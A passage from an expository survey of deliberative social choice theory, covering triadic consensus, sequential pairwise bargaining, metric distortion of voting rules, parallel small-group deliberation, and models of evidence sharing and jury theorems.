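A participant who cares about the final decision might accept a worse result in one meeting to influence later ones. The early version of the process, which used the simpler voting rule and discarded all three tokens after a three-way tie, could be manipulated in this way. In an example from *Triadic Consensus*, four people are at 0, 5, 6 and 7, and the program draws those at 0, 5 and 7. If they vote honestly, 5 wins with the votes of the other two. If the person at 7 votes for 0 instead, each member gets one vote, all three tokens are discarded, and the person at 6 wins the whole process, which the person at 7 prefers. The person at 5 can prevent this by voting for 0. If the others vote honestly, 5 still wins, but if the person at 7 votes for 0, then 0 wins.

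The 2016 version has a more elaborate meeting in which honesty is enough. The program picks two of the three members at random. The opinion of one becomes the provisional winner, and the other makes the first proposal. All three vote between the proposal and the provisional winner, and the member who loses the vote proposes next. A proposer can also move to end the meeting, which takes a majority. Under what Goel and Lee call truthful bargaining, members always vote for the option they prefer. On their turn, they propose the option closest to themselves among those that lie on the way from the provisional winner both to themselves and to at least one other member. If no such option exists, they move to end the meeting.

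Suppose the triad of 1, 4 and 10 starts with 10 as the provisional winner and the resident at 1 as proposer. That resident proposes 4, the closest option to 1 that lies on the way from 10 to both 1 and 4. A proposal of 1 would also beat 10, but the resident at 10 could then propose 4 and win the next vote, so the resident at 1 would gain nothing. The proposal of 4 passes by two votes to one. The resident at 10 proposes next, finds nothing above 4 that either of the others would support, and moves to end, and everyone agrees.

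The proof that nobody gains by deviating compares two runs of the process with identical token draws. Everyone bargains truthfully in the first run, and one person deviates in the second. A meeting cannot end without the consent of at least one honest member, and honest members consent only when they have nothing left to gain. The deviator can therefore only leave a meeting's result unchanged, push it further from their own opinion, or keep the meeting from ending. Later triads preserve this order, because taking the middle of three options never moves a token in the honest run past its counterpart in the other run. Whatever the draws, the final result of the honest run is at least as close to the deviator's opinion as that of the other run. Truthful bargaining is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to deviate, and it remains one from any point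 in the process onwards.

The theorem does not cover people who collude. In the earlier version, Goel and Lee prove that a majority-rule meeting resists coalitions, but only if participants care only about their current group's result. As evidence that real groups settle on the middle, they cite a 1978 experiment by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott, in which committees of five tended to choose the Condorcet winner when there was one. The theory that predicts this outcome performed best of the 16 that Fiorina and Plott compared.

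### Pairs with a fallback outcome

*Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to reach a group decision through a series of pairs. The process starts with one person's ideal outcome. In each round, a program picks two people at random and shows them the latest result, which is the fallback if they fail to agree. Whatever they agree on becomes the next pair's fallback. Nobody has to list all the options in advance, which could be impossible for a question such as how a university should spend millions on its campus.

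The model uses Nash bargaining, a standard economic account of how two people strike a deal. Each person's gain is how much closer the deal is to their ideal point than the fallback is. The two choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains, and neither accepts a loss. Suppose the residents at 2 and 4 bargain with a fallback of 10.

| Deal | Gain for the resident at 2 | Gain for the resident at 4 | Product |
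|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

They agree on 4, which is the median of 2, 4 and 10. In any median graph, the deal is the median of the two ideal points and the fallback. To see why, suppose the median is at distances *α* and *β* from the two ideal points and *γ* from the fallback. The fallback is then *α* + *γ* from one ideal point and *β* + *γ* from the other. The ideal points are *α* + *β* apart, so no option's distances to them can total less than that, and the two people's gains add up to at most 2*γ*. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, and at the median each person gains exactly *γ*. In the table, *γ* is 6 and the largest product is 36.

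If the fallback lies between the two people's positions, as when the residents at 1 and 10 inherit a fallback of 4, any change would hurt one of them, so the result stays at 4. An extreme member can therefore move the result only with a partner who wants to move it in the same direction.

The worst-case distortion follows from the yes-or-no questions. Suppose a fraction *f* of the population, less than half, would answer yes to a question. A random pair agrees on yes with probability *f*² and on no with probability (1 − *f*)². Otherwise the previous answer stands. In the long run, the answer is yes with probability *f*²/(*f*² + (1 − *f*)²). When it is yes, a fraction 1 − *f* of people disagree with it, and when it is no, a fraction *f* do. Dividing the expected disagreement by *f*, the lowest possible, gives

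(1 − f) / (f² + (1 − f)²)

This ratio is largest when the minority is about 29 per cent, where it equals (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207, which Fain and colleagues round up to 1.208. The effect of the starting point fades fast, and the expected distortion after *t* rounds is at most 1.208 + 6/2ᵗ. Nine rounds bring it below 1.22 and involve at most 20 people, whatever the size of the population. Reporting one's ideal point honestly in every round is again an equilibrium.

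This does not contradict the limit on pairs, because that limit applies to results that depend only on the two people in the pair. With a fallback of 10, the residents at 2 and 4 settle on 4, but with a fallback of 1 they would settle on 2. The fallback acts as a third opinion that breaks the tie between them. The formulas give the following expected distortions for a vote between two options.

| Mechanism | One dissenter among 101 people | Minority of 29 per cent in a very large population |
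|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a fallback | 1.98 | 1.41 |
| Pairs with a fallback | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| Triads | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The chain cannot match the triads because two of the three opinions in every round come from new people. In the token process, all three opinions may already be the product of earlier meetings, so chance errors cancel out as the process goes on. In the chain, even the thousandth result lies between the ideal points of the last two people. Fain and colleagues prove that no mechanism with this property can guarantee less than 9/8. In their example, each person answers a great many yes-or-no questions, saying yes to each with a probability of one quarter. The best option is no on every question, but any two people both say yes to about a sixteenth of the questions, and every compromise between them keeps those yeses. The figure is again 9/8 by coincidence, since the two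 proofs rest on different assumptions.

If the options are already known, a vote also makes better use of 19 people than a chain of pairs. With a minority of 29 per cent, the chain ends on the minority's option about 15 per cent of the time. If the same 19 people voted between the two options, the minority would win less than 3 per cent of the time, and the distortion would be about 1.04. The chain is useful when there are too many options to list and the people cannot all negotiate at once. Fain and colleagues show that a joint negotiation can get stuck. If some people are at 0 and others at 1, and everyone must agree to a change, the group can never leave a fallback between 0 and 1, because each move makes somebody worse off.

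The bound also depends on fair bargaining. In simulations of the chain, *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) reports a mean distortion of 1.16 with Nash bargaining. With selfish bargainers, the mean is 1.24, which exceeds the theoretical bound of 1.208.

### When people defer to the draft

In Nash bargaining, the last result serves only as a threat, the outcome if talks fail. But people who receive a written draft may also respect it, or avoid the effort and awkwardness of rewriting it. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) gives the example of a research laboratory where a professor drafts a rule and random pairs of students then revise it. Students who want large changes might propose only small ones.

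In their model, opinions lie on a line, and each person moves a fraction *λ* of the way from their ideal point towards the draft before bargaining. This shrinks all distances from the draft by the same factor, so the new result lies the same fraction short of where it would otherwise have been:

new result = (1 − λ) × median of the two ideal points and the draft + λ × draft

With *λ* = 0.5, the residents at 2 and 4 who receive a draft of 10 behave as if they wanted 6 and 7. They agree on 7, halfway between the draft and the 4 they would have chosen without this pull.

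Tu and Goel measure the influence of the first draft by comparing two runs that start at opposite ends of the line and draw the same pairs. In each round, the expected gap between the runs shrinks to at most (1 + *λ*)/2 of its previous size. A stronger pull therefore slows the process, but it also makes the result steadier, because each pair changes the draft less and the draft comes to reflect many pairs instead of the last few. The table shows both effects for opinions spread evenly along the line.

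| Pull towards the draft (λ) | Rounds that suffice to close the gap to 1 per cent | Long-run distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 1.04 to 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 1.007 to 1.009 |

Tu and Goel prove that a stronger pull never raises the long-run expected social cost, whatever the distribution of opinions, but it doesn't always lower that cost. With two camps and a minority of 29 per cent, the distortion is 1.207 for every *λ*. A strong pull keeps the draft near a point about 15 per cent of the way towards the minority's option, rather than letting it land on that option 15 per cent of the time, and the expected social cost is the same.

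As *λ* approaches 1, the draft settles near the point where the expected change from the next pair is zero. If opinions are symmetrical, that point is the median. For the five residents, it is about 3.4, between their median of 3 and their average of 4, and the distortion is about 1.03. Without any pull, the long-run distortion is about 1.17.

The long-run result may take too many rounds to matter, though. With *λ* = 0.9, two runs that began at opposite ends of the line are still at least 39 per cent of its length apart after nine rounds, so whoever writes the first draft has considerable power. The model also uses the same *λ* for everyone, whereas in a real laboratory some students would defer to the professor more than others.

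### Awkward options and changing minds

The theorem on triads does not apply to many public decisions, because they do not fit a median graph. Suppose three residents must divide a fixed budget among a barrier, a school and a park, and each wants all of it for a different project. No single division lies between each pair of their preferred budgets, and a majority can defeat any proposal. An equal split loses to one that shares the park's money between the barrier and the school. The resident who wants the park can then win over one of the others by offering that resident's project more money.

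Fain and colleagues prove that the chain of pairs has a distortion of at most 4/3 when each person wants the whole budget spent on a single project, and at most 3 in any space of options. The bound of 3 is tight. In their example, one central compromise would suit everybody fairly well, but each pair has its own alternative that both members prefer very slightly and that is almost three times as far from everyone else as the compromise is. Each round then produces another of these alternatives. Fain and colleagues consider the example contrived, but they have no general account of which spaces avoid this problem.

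A more basic omission is that the models keep ideal points fixed, so nobody learns anything. If the resident who wants to spend 10 million is the only one who has read the flood maps, a triad that discussed the reasons might move to 10 million. In the model, the triad discards that figure as an outlier, which protects the process from extremists but also excludes a well-informed minority.

In one version of Goel and Lee's method, the members of a triad adopt its middle opinion instead of passing on tokens, and the same guarantee holds. But those members change their minds because two others outnumber them, not because of an argument, and the target is still the median of the original opinions, whereas real discussion would move the target. A resident who gave up a token in the first round would never hear later arguments that might have changed the opinion they acted on. Fain and colleagues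 leave open what happens if each person's opinion shifts a little towards their partner's and towards the fallback.

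## Theorems on parallel small groups whose results are counted

When small groups pass a decision along, each has to wait for an earlier one to finish. If they all meet at the same time, a city can hold its discussions in one afternoon, but it then needs an aggregation rule to combine hundreds of separate results. Counting ballots without any discussion would be much cheaper, so theorems on parallel groups compare the groups' distortion with the lowest that voting alone can guarantee.

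### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose option A lies at 0 and option B at 1. Sixty per cent of voters stand at 0.45, slightly nearer to A, and the other 40 per cent stand at B. A wins by 60 to 40. But the average distance to A is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.67, while the average distance to B is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, so voters are on average about twice as far from the winner as from the loser. If the 60 per cent had stood at 0 instead, A would have been the better option and the ballots would have been identical, so these ballots alone cannot show which option is better.

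Hidden differences of this kind cause the limit of 3 for rules that use only rankings and no chance. Some rules reach that limit, including Plurality Veto, which Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe introduced in 2022. Under this rule, each option starts with one point for every first-choice vote. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favorite option among those that still have points, and the last option to lose all its points wins.

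Using chance lowers the limit on distortion. In the earlier example of ten people who split five to five, a coin toss picks the bad option only half the time, so the expected distortion is about 2 instead of 3. With more options, no rule that uses chance can guarantee an expected distortion below 2.1126, the highest lower bound proven so far. In *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) present a rule that guarantees 2.1248. They credit the main ideas of the analysis to two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Their rule builds on a game in which two players each name an option and a random voter picks the winner. The best strategy is to name options at random with certain probabilities, and those probabilities can serve as a lottery for choosing the outcome.

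Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) point out in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that such lotteries can give many candidates a chance of winning, including some whom most voters find unacceptable, and that they are hard to explain and audit. They prove that a lottery between two well-chosen candidates always has a distortion below 3, though their proof guarantees only a minuscule improvement. No lottery between two candidates can guarantee a distortion below 7/3.

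Many voting methods use less information than full rankings. A tournament rule uses only the results of head-to-head contests between options. The Copeland rule, which goes back to the thirteenth-century philosopher Ramon Llull, elects the option that wins the most contests, and its distortion is 5. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) presents a tournament rule with lower distortion and raises the lower bound on distortion for all tournament rules that do not use chance. The table shows how the limits depend on the information available.

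| Information taken from the ballots | Best guarantee without chance | Best guarantee with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Who wins each head-to-head contest | 5 or lower | 4 |
| Each option's share of the vote in each contest | Between 3.18 and 3.83 | 3 |
| Full rankings | 3 | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

### The same vote in groups of three

Suppose an organiser puts the voters into random groups of three, and each group picks the option with the smaller total distance from its members. In a group with two people at 0.45 and one at B, the total distance is 0.45 + 0.45 + 1 = 1.9 to A and 0.55 + 0.55 + 0 = 1.1 to B. The group picks B because its one committed member cares far more than the other two. A wins only in groups whose members all stand at 0.45, which make up 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, of the groups, so B wins in about 78 per cent.

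Fifteen groups are enough to show this, since A wins a majority of them less than once in 100 tries. A single panel of the same 45 people would err even less often if it weighed everyone's distances correctly, but all 45 would have to do that in one conversation.

The improvement from dividing people into groups depends entirely on the assumption that a group's members learn how much each of them cares and act on it. If each group simply took a majority vote, A would win about 65 per cent of the groups, a larger margin than in the original ballot.

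The result has a lower social cost, but it overrules a 60 per cent majority. Voters at 0.45 who were in no group would know only that most people preferred A and that B won. The theorems do not address whether these voters would accept the result.

### Why each group compares only two options

Goel and colleagues show that, with more than two options, letting every group choose its favourite and then counting the results gains nothing in the worst case. Suppose 100 people meet in groups of three. One compromise lies slightly more than 1 unit from everybody. Each of the 161,700 possible groups also has its own option, 1 unit from its three members and 3 units from everyone else. Each group picks its own option because all three members like it slightly better than the compromise. No group names the compromise, so no method of counting favourites can select it. The winning option is on average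 2.94 units from the population, and in larger populations the distortion can get arbitrarily close to 3.

This is essentially the example that limits the chain of pairs to a distortion of 3. Slightly larger groups do not remove the problem, because group size would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of options, as a random panel's does.

Goel and colleagues instead ask each group to compare only two options. When the choice is between the compromise and a tailor-made option, the only group that picks the tailor-made option is the one made up of the three people it suits. The other 161,699 possible groups all pick the compromise, so it wins every such contest and therefore the whole election.

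Groups could equally well rank all the options by total distance, since a full ranking contains the result of every contest. Either way, the count has to use more than the groups' first choices. Plurality Veto is one of the best rules for individual ballots, but it is a poor way to combine the groups' results because it always elects some group's first choice. In this example, it would pick one of the tailor-made options.

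Goel and colleagues use Copeland's rule. An option gets one point for each contest in which it wins more than half the groups and half a point for each tie, and the option with the most points wins. The winner, W, may still lose to some rival X. If it does, there must be a third option Y such that W at least ties with Y and Y at least ties with X. Otherwise X would beat W and everything that W beats or ties with, and would have more points than W. Errors can therefore compound over at most two contests. If the winner of one contest never has more than *r* times the social cost of the loser, the distortion of the whole procedure is at most *r*².

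### What each group size guarantees

To find *r*, we give each person in a contest between W and X a bias, which is their distance to W minus their distance to X, all divided by the distance between W and X. The bias is 1 for someone at X, −1 for someone at W, and 0 for someone indifferent. In Goel and colleagues' averaging model, a group adds up its members' biases and picks X if the total is positive and W if it is negative. The groups of three above followed this rule.

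Let γ be the average bias in the whole population. With the distance between W and X as the unit, W's average distance from people exceeds X's by γ. The two averages add up to at least 1, because no route from W to X through a person is shorter than the direct one. It follows that

social cost of W / social cost of X ≤ (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

The remaining step is to find how large γ can be if W still wins at least half the groups. With individual votes the maximum is 0.5, which gives the familiar ratio of 3. With pairs it is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and with groups of three it is 0.25 to within 0.0001. In the example with A and B, the average bias towards B is 0.34, which is low enough for A to win a majority of ballots but too high for A to win half the groups of three.

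Pairs do badly because two equally committed opponents tie. Suppose 71 per cent of people stand at X and 29 per cent at W. Half of all random pairs include at least one person from W's camp, so W wins half the pairs if every tie goes to W. W's social cost is then about 2.41 times X's. With a third option such errors can compound, and the distortion of the Copeland rule with pairs is exactly 3 + √2, or about 4.414. That improves on Copeland's 5 for individual ballots, but Plurality Veto achieves 3 without any discussion.

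A third member breaks these ties. The ratio for one contest falls to 5/3, and its square is about 2.78. Groups of three therefore beat every rule that combines individual rankings without using chance.

Goel and colleagues also study a random-choice model, in which a group picks each option with a probability equal to its supporters' share of the total strength of feeling. For example, a group with two people at 0.45, who have a strength of 0.1 each, and one person at B, who has a strength of 1, picks B with probability 1/1.2, or 83 per cent. Over all groups of three, B wins about 70 per cent of the time.

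This model has two interpretations. In the first, people speak up in proportion to how much they care, and the group then adopts the view of whoever happens to be speaking. In the second, each member switches sides with a probability equal to the other side's share of the total strength, and then the opinion of one random member decides.

The table gives the guarantees for the Copeland rule and the lower bounds for any deterministic rule that uses only the groups' results.

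| Group size | Averaging: guarantee | Averaging: floor | Random choice: guarantee | Random choice: floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.414 | 2.41 | 3.35 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 1.51 |
| 4 | None calculated | 1.40 | 1.91 | 1.37 |

Random choice has better guarantees than averaging for groups of two and three because it splits ties evenly, whereas averaging, in the worst case, resolves every tie the wrong way. Since each discussion in this model involves chance, Goel and colleagues compare it with voting rules that also use chance. Groups of four have a guarantee of 1.91, and no such rule can guarantee better than 2.11. Groups of three have a guarantee of 2.31, which Goel and colleagues noted was better than the 2.74 of the best voting rule then known. The lottery by Cai and colleagues now guarantees 2.1248 without any discussion, so under random choice, four is the smallest group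 size with a proven advantage over voting.

In both models, distortion approaches 1 as groups grow, however many options there are. For groups of *k* people, the excess over 1 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k* under averaging and at least about as fast as 1/√*k* under random choice. But groups have to stay small enough to talk. Under averaging, no odd group size can guarantee distortion below (*k* + 2)/*k*, so groups of nine cannot guarantee less than about 1.22, and guaranteeing 1.1 would take at least 21 people per group. Experiments on discussion give reason to doubt that 21 people can hold a real exchange.

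Goel and colleagues conjecture that the cases behind these floors are the worst possible for a single contest. If they are right, the Copeland rule guarantees the square of the floor, which is 1.96 for groups of five and 1.49 for groups of nine.

In theory, the number of groups needed is modest. Under averaging, where each group can rank all the options, the number needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Under random choice, it grows slightly faster than the number of options, because a group's decision on one pair of options does not determine its decision on another. The total number of participants under averaging is comparable to that of a single random panel, but nobody has to talk with more than two or three others.

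### Matching people who disagree

Random groups waste many of their discussions. In the example with A and B, 52 per cent of random pairs consist of two people from the same camp, who have nothing to settle. *Deliberation via Matching* proposes a procedure that uses pairs more efficiently:

1. For each pair of options, everyone states which of the two they prefer.
2. The organiser matches supporters of one option with supporters of the other until one side runs out.
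3. Each matched pair talks and picks the option with the smaller total distance from the two of them.
4. Each option's score is the number of people who prefer it, plus a fixed weight for every discussion it wins.
5. A tournament rule uses the scores to choose the overall winner.

With 100 voters in the running example, 40 pairs form and 20 of A's supporters remain unmatched. Every pair picks B, because the person at 0.45 only slightly prefers A. If a discussion counts as much as a vote, A scores 60 and B scores 40 + 40 = 80, so B wins.

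When there are only two options, the distortion of this procedure is at most 2. If the options are a distance *d* apart, anyone who votes for the winner is at least *d*/2 from the loser. When the winner wins a discussion between two people, their distances from the loser add up to at least *d*. It follows that if the winner's score is a fraction *s* of the number of voters, its social cost is at most 2/*s* − 1 times the loser's. In an ordinary vote *s* can be as low as one half, so the bound on distortion is 3. Matching raises the minimum to two thirds, which lowers the bound to 2.

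No other way of arranging the pairs can improve on this without using chance. Suppose A is at 0 and B is at 2. Two of three people vote for A, the third, who is at B, votes for B, and every discussion between opponents ends in favour of B. The two A voters might be at A, with each discussion a tie that went to B, in which case B's total distance from the voters is twice A's. Or they might be at the midpoint, in which case A's total distance is twice B's. The votes and the discussion results are the same in both cases, so a rule that doesn't use chance must choose the same winner in both.

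More options make the problem harder. If discussions count as much as votes and the Copeland rule picks the winner, the distortion is exactly 4. The main theorem shows that the distortion falls to 3 if each discussion has a weight of about 0.73 and a more lenient tournament rule picks the winner. Under this rule, an option qualifies if, for every rival, it gets at least about 37 per cent of the combined score against that rival, or gets at least that much against a third option that gets at least about 63 per cent against the rival. No other choice of weight and threshold gives this procedure a distortion below 3.

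*Deliberation via Matching* compares this result with a floor of 3.11 for tournament rules that use neither chance nor discussion. Lin and Wang have since raised that floor to 3.18 with a computer-assisted construction of 17 candidates, so the advantage of discussion is slightly larger than in the original comparison. This advantage holds only over other tournament rules, because Plurality Veto also guarantees 3 without discussion. The guarantee also does not mean that the procedure picks the better option in ordinary cases. In the example with A and B, the tuned version gives A about 46 per cent of the combined score, which is enough to qualify, so the rule could elect either option.

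The stronger argument for matching is that each person has less to do. Under Plurality Veto, voters must be able to compare every option with every other. The matching procedure draws a separate random sample for each pair of options, and the size of each sample depends on the number of options but not on the population. With 20 options there are 190 pairs, so drawing 1,000 people for each pair fills 190,000 places. In a country of 50 million, most people would take no part, and the chance that a given person is drawn more than once is about 1 in 140,000. In a sufficiently large electorate, almost everybody who takes part therefore makes one comparison and has at most one discussion.

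Sampling also supports the assumption that discussion leaves opinions unchanged, because the people who talk are too few to change what the population wants, even if they change their own minds. But the procedure therefore uses discussion to measure how strongly people feel rather than to improve their views. It remains open whether a different use of pairs could bring the distortion below 3 with many options, since the proven lower bound is only 2.

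### When influence does not follow strength of feeling

All these guarantees assume that a group's choice reflects how much its members care. Goel and colleagues justify this with the example of someone very close to one option who meets someone indifferent. The first person can plausibly persuade the second, and they then choose the option with the lower total distance. But other things besides strength of feeling also give people influence in a conversation.

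Goel and colleagues analyse a variant of the random-choice model in which a member's influence is the square root of their strength of feeling, so someone who cares a quarter as much has half as much influence. The guarantee for groups of three rises from 2.31 to 2.98, just below the limit for voting without chance and well above the 2.1248 that a lottery achieves. As groups get larger, the bound falls towards 2 instead of 1. A larger group is a more accurate sample of the population, but it still gives mild preferences too much influence. In the example with A and B, B would still win, but with about 58 per cent of the groups of three instead of 70.

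Another variant makes people less willing to change their minds by multiplying each member's probability of switching sides by a factor β between 0 and 1. One random member's opinion then decides for the group. Setting β = 1 gives the original random-choice model, while at β = 0 nobody switches and the count of groups reproduces the ordinary vote. In the running example, B wins a majority of groups of three if β is above about one third, so discussion can correct the result even when people are less willing to switch. But for any β below 1, the bound stays above 1 however large the groups become.

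Exaggeration is a greater threat because members have a reason to exaggerate. When there are only two options, overstating a preference can only move the group towards the option the member prefers. In a group with two people at 0.45 and one at B, the two win if each persuades the others that their strength of feeling is above 0.5 instead of the true 0.1. If everybody claims the maximum, each group of three follows its majority, and the count has the same winner in every contest as the original ballots. The distortion of the Copeland rule then rises from at most 2.78 back to 5, which is worse than a good voting rule achieves without discussion.

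Goel and Lee proved that people in their token-passing groups of three do best by being honest. Neither Goel and colleagues nor *Deliberation via Matching* proves this for their own models. Discussion may still restrain exaggeration, since people have to give reasons and others can question them. For example, a person at 0.45 may find it hard to explain why B would be a disaster. But the models don't include reasons or questions, so the theorems don't show that real conversations offer this protection.

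Organisers could also ask voters directly how strongly they feel. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) studies ballots on which voters add this information to their rankings. Such ballots would take far less effort than thousands of conversations, but voters can exaggerate on them without having to defend their claims. Coarse labels also reveal little. Goel and colleagues describe an earlier scheme in which voters label each preference as strong or weak. Even with the best threshold between the two labels, it cannot guarantee a distortion below 3. If everyone's preferences get the same label, the ballots contain no more information than ordinary rankings.

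Status and eloquence can distort the result even when everybody is honest. If the most articulate member of each group always gets their way, and being articulate is unrelated to a person's position, A wins 60 per cent of the groups, the same share as in the ballot, and the discussions have achieved nothing. If A's supporters are better educated or more used to speaking in public, A's lead grows. A milder advantage may not change the result. Under averaging, two people at 0.45 would each need more than five times the weight of the person at B to win their group, though in a closer contest a much smaller advantage would be enough.

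Experiments, including the deliberative polls discussed below, are needed to measure how large such advantages are in practice. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out differences in persuasive skill. The models also leave out party loyalty, which can lead people to follow a party's position, especially on subjects they know little about. This is particularly troublesome for a method that relies on counting many groups, because a party's signal reaches every group at once, much as a slanted briefing reaches a whole panel. An unusually eloquent person affects only one group, and such effects tend to cancel out over hundreds of groups.

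## Models of whether discussion leads groups to the truth

In the theorems on triads, chains and parallel groups, a decision is better the closer it comes to what people want. For questions of fact, such as whether a sea wall will hold back a storm, theorists instead calculate how likely a group is to be right and whether talking before the vote improves its chances, which depends heavily on who speaks and why.

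### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result, published in 1785 by the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet, concerns voting without discussion. Suppose a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and each member independently has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

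If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 11 such voters, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time, and with 101, about 98 per cent. If each voter is right only 51 per cent of the time, it takes about 10,000 voters to reach the same 98 per cent. The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each voter is more often wrong than right. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong in about 98 per cent of cases.

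Voters who have never met and who vote in secret can still fail the independence condition of Condorcet's jury theorem, because they may have read the same engineer's report. Suppose the report is correct 80 per cent of the time, and each voter has a 70 per cent chance of being right when it is correct and a 30 per cent chance when it is misleading. Each voter is then right 62 per cent of the time, which seems to meet the theorem's other condition, that each voter be right more often than not. But the majority in a very large electorate is right only 80 per cent of the time, because most voters are wrong when the report is misleading.

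The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, that voters err independently and that the typical voter is right more often than wrong. Voters' errors may well be independent once we hold fixed everything that influences several of them at once. But some of those shared influences will be misleading, and under them the typical voter is wrong more often than right. The two assumptions are therefore rarely true together, so the conclusion that huge electorates are infallible is untenable. The more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones is easier to defend.

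### Pooling evidence and counting it twice

Discussion gives people more influences in common, which seems to make the group less likely to reach the truth, but it also lets them combine what they know, which a vote alone cannot do. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) models both effects. The model has a fixed number of sources of evidence, each of which points towards the truth on average but with random noise. Each person has access to some of the sources, adds up their evidence, and votes accordingly.

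In one example with five noisy sources of evidence, a person who has one source is right 69 per cent of the time, and a person who has all five is right 87 per cent of the time. No group, however large, can do better than 87 per cent, because the five sources together are sometimes misleading.

A group is sure to match that figure if more than half its members have all five sources. Without discussion, this would require each person to have a probability of about 0.87 of getting each source, since 0.87⁵ is roughly one half. In the example the probability is only 0.2. Discussion gives people a second chance to get the sources they lack. In a large group somebody will almost certainly share each source, and each listener absorbs it with a probability of 0.85. Each person's probability of having a given source then rises to 0.88, and of having all five to 0.53. A large group that talks therefore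 approaches 87 per cent accuracy, while one that only votes stays below it.

Dietrich and Spiekermann identify three ways in which a simple vote uses evidence poorly. First, a fact that many people know affects many votes, even if it is weak evidence. Second, a well-informed member has no more votes than an ill-informed one. Third, different people may know facts that are revealing only in combination. Discussion reliably reduces the second and third problems, but it can make the first worse.

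Suppose five people each know one fact about the sea wall. The first person's fact favours building it, with a strength of 3, and each of the other four facts counts against it, with a strength of 2. Without discussion the group votes four to one against the wall, which is correct, because the total evidence is 8 to 3 against. Now suppose only the first person speaks. Each of the others compares that fact with only their own, 3 to 2, and changes sides. The group then votes unanimously for the wall, because the other four never shared their facts with each other.

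In simulations, Dietrich and Spiekermann found four conditions under which discussion did this kind of harm:

- members started with entirely separate evidence;
- members were bad at sharing but good at absorbing what others shared;
- some evidence was much easier to share than the rest;
- some evidence was much easier to absorb than the rest.

They recommend discussions in which many people contribute and no type of evidence has an advantage, as a vivid anecdote does over a table of tide measurements, though some members may speak more than others. Their model assumes that chance determines who shares what, but real speakers usually share information for a purpose.

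### When only the dissenters speak

In *You All Need to Hear This*, Rosa Bauer and Adrian Haret give people a simple motive for speaking, which is to correct a majority that they believe to be wrong. There are two possible answers and a fixed stock of facts, each supporting one of them. The better answer is the one with more facts on its side. The process runs as follows:

1. Each person draws the same number of facts at random and votes for the answer that more of them support.
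2. Everyone who disagrees with the majority discloses all the facts they have for their own side.
3. Everybody adds these facts to their own and votes again.
4. The process repeats until nobody disagrees or the dissenters have nothing new to disclose.

In their example, five facts support answer A and four support answer B, so A is better. The nine facts are split evenly among three people. The first two people each have two facts for A and one for B, and the third has one for A and two for B. The vote is two to one for A. The third person dissents and discloses their two facts for B, which are new to the others. The first two people now have two facts for A and three for B, so they switch. The vote is now unanimous for B, the worse answer, even though the discussion was honest. The discussion ends there because nobody has a reason to say more.

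A larger group does not correct this when each person has only three facts. If thousands of people each draw three facts from the same nine, each has a probability of about 60 per cent of favouring A, so the first vote almost certainly goes to A, as Condorcet's theorem implies. The dissenters together have all four facts for B, and they disclose them all. Everyone then knows four facts for B and at most three for A, so everyone switches to B. Discussion therefore almost certainly moves the group from the right answer to the wrong one.

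The outcome is different if everyone starts with five facts. The first vote again goes to A, and the dissenters again disclose all four facts for B. Most people then switch to B, but about one person in 126 started with all five facts for A and still favours it. These people are now the dissenters, so they disclose those facts. Everyone can then see that A leads by five facts to four, and the vote returns to A. Large groups are more likely to recover in this way because they are more likely to include someone who started with all five facts for A. This is about 55 per cent likely in a group of 100 and almost certain in a town of thousands.

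Bauer and Haret prove the general rule for groups that grow without limit and people who start with an odd number of facts. If each person starts with more facts than exist for the worse answer, the group ends up with the better one, apart from a narrow band of cases that the proof does not settle. With that many or fewer, the group ends up unanimously wrong. Either way, the discussion is almost certain to end within two rounds.

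If there are 100 facts and 60 support the better answer, the condition for success requires each person to know at least 41 of them before the discussion begins. Bauer and Haret concede that it is probably more realistic to assume that people know less.

They also ran simulations in which facts for one answer were easier to find. When people knew little, the group did much better if evidence for the better answer was slightly harder to find. Supporters of that answer then tended to start in the minority, so they spoke first, and their evidence usually decided the outcome.

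This odd result comes from the assumption that the majority keeps quiet. If both sides disclosed their facts in the first round, a large group would have all the evidence at once and choose correctly. A chair could achieve this by asking the majority for its reasons too. Bauer and Haret instead recommend letting people keep replying. They contrast Google Maps, where a business can answer a review but the reviewer cannot answer back, with academic conferences, where reviewers can reply to one another as often as necessary. Stopping after one round would leave the wrong answer in place in the town where everyone starts with five facts, but extra rounds would not help the town where everyone starts with three, because nobody there dissents.

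In the model, members never lie, accept every fact they hear, and give all facts equal weight. Chingoma and Haret (2023) had already studied this kind of disclosure in *Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure*, but their model did not draw facts at random. The random draw lets Bauer and Haret calculate how often disclosure goes wrong.

### Everyone together or representatives in a second round

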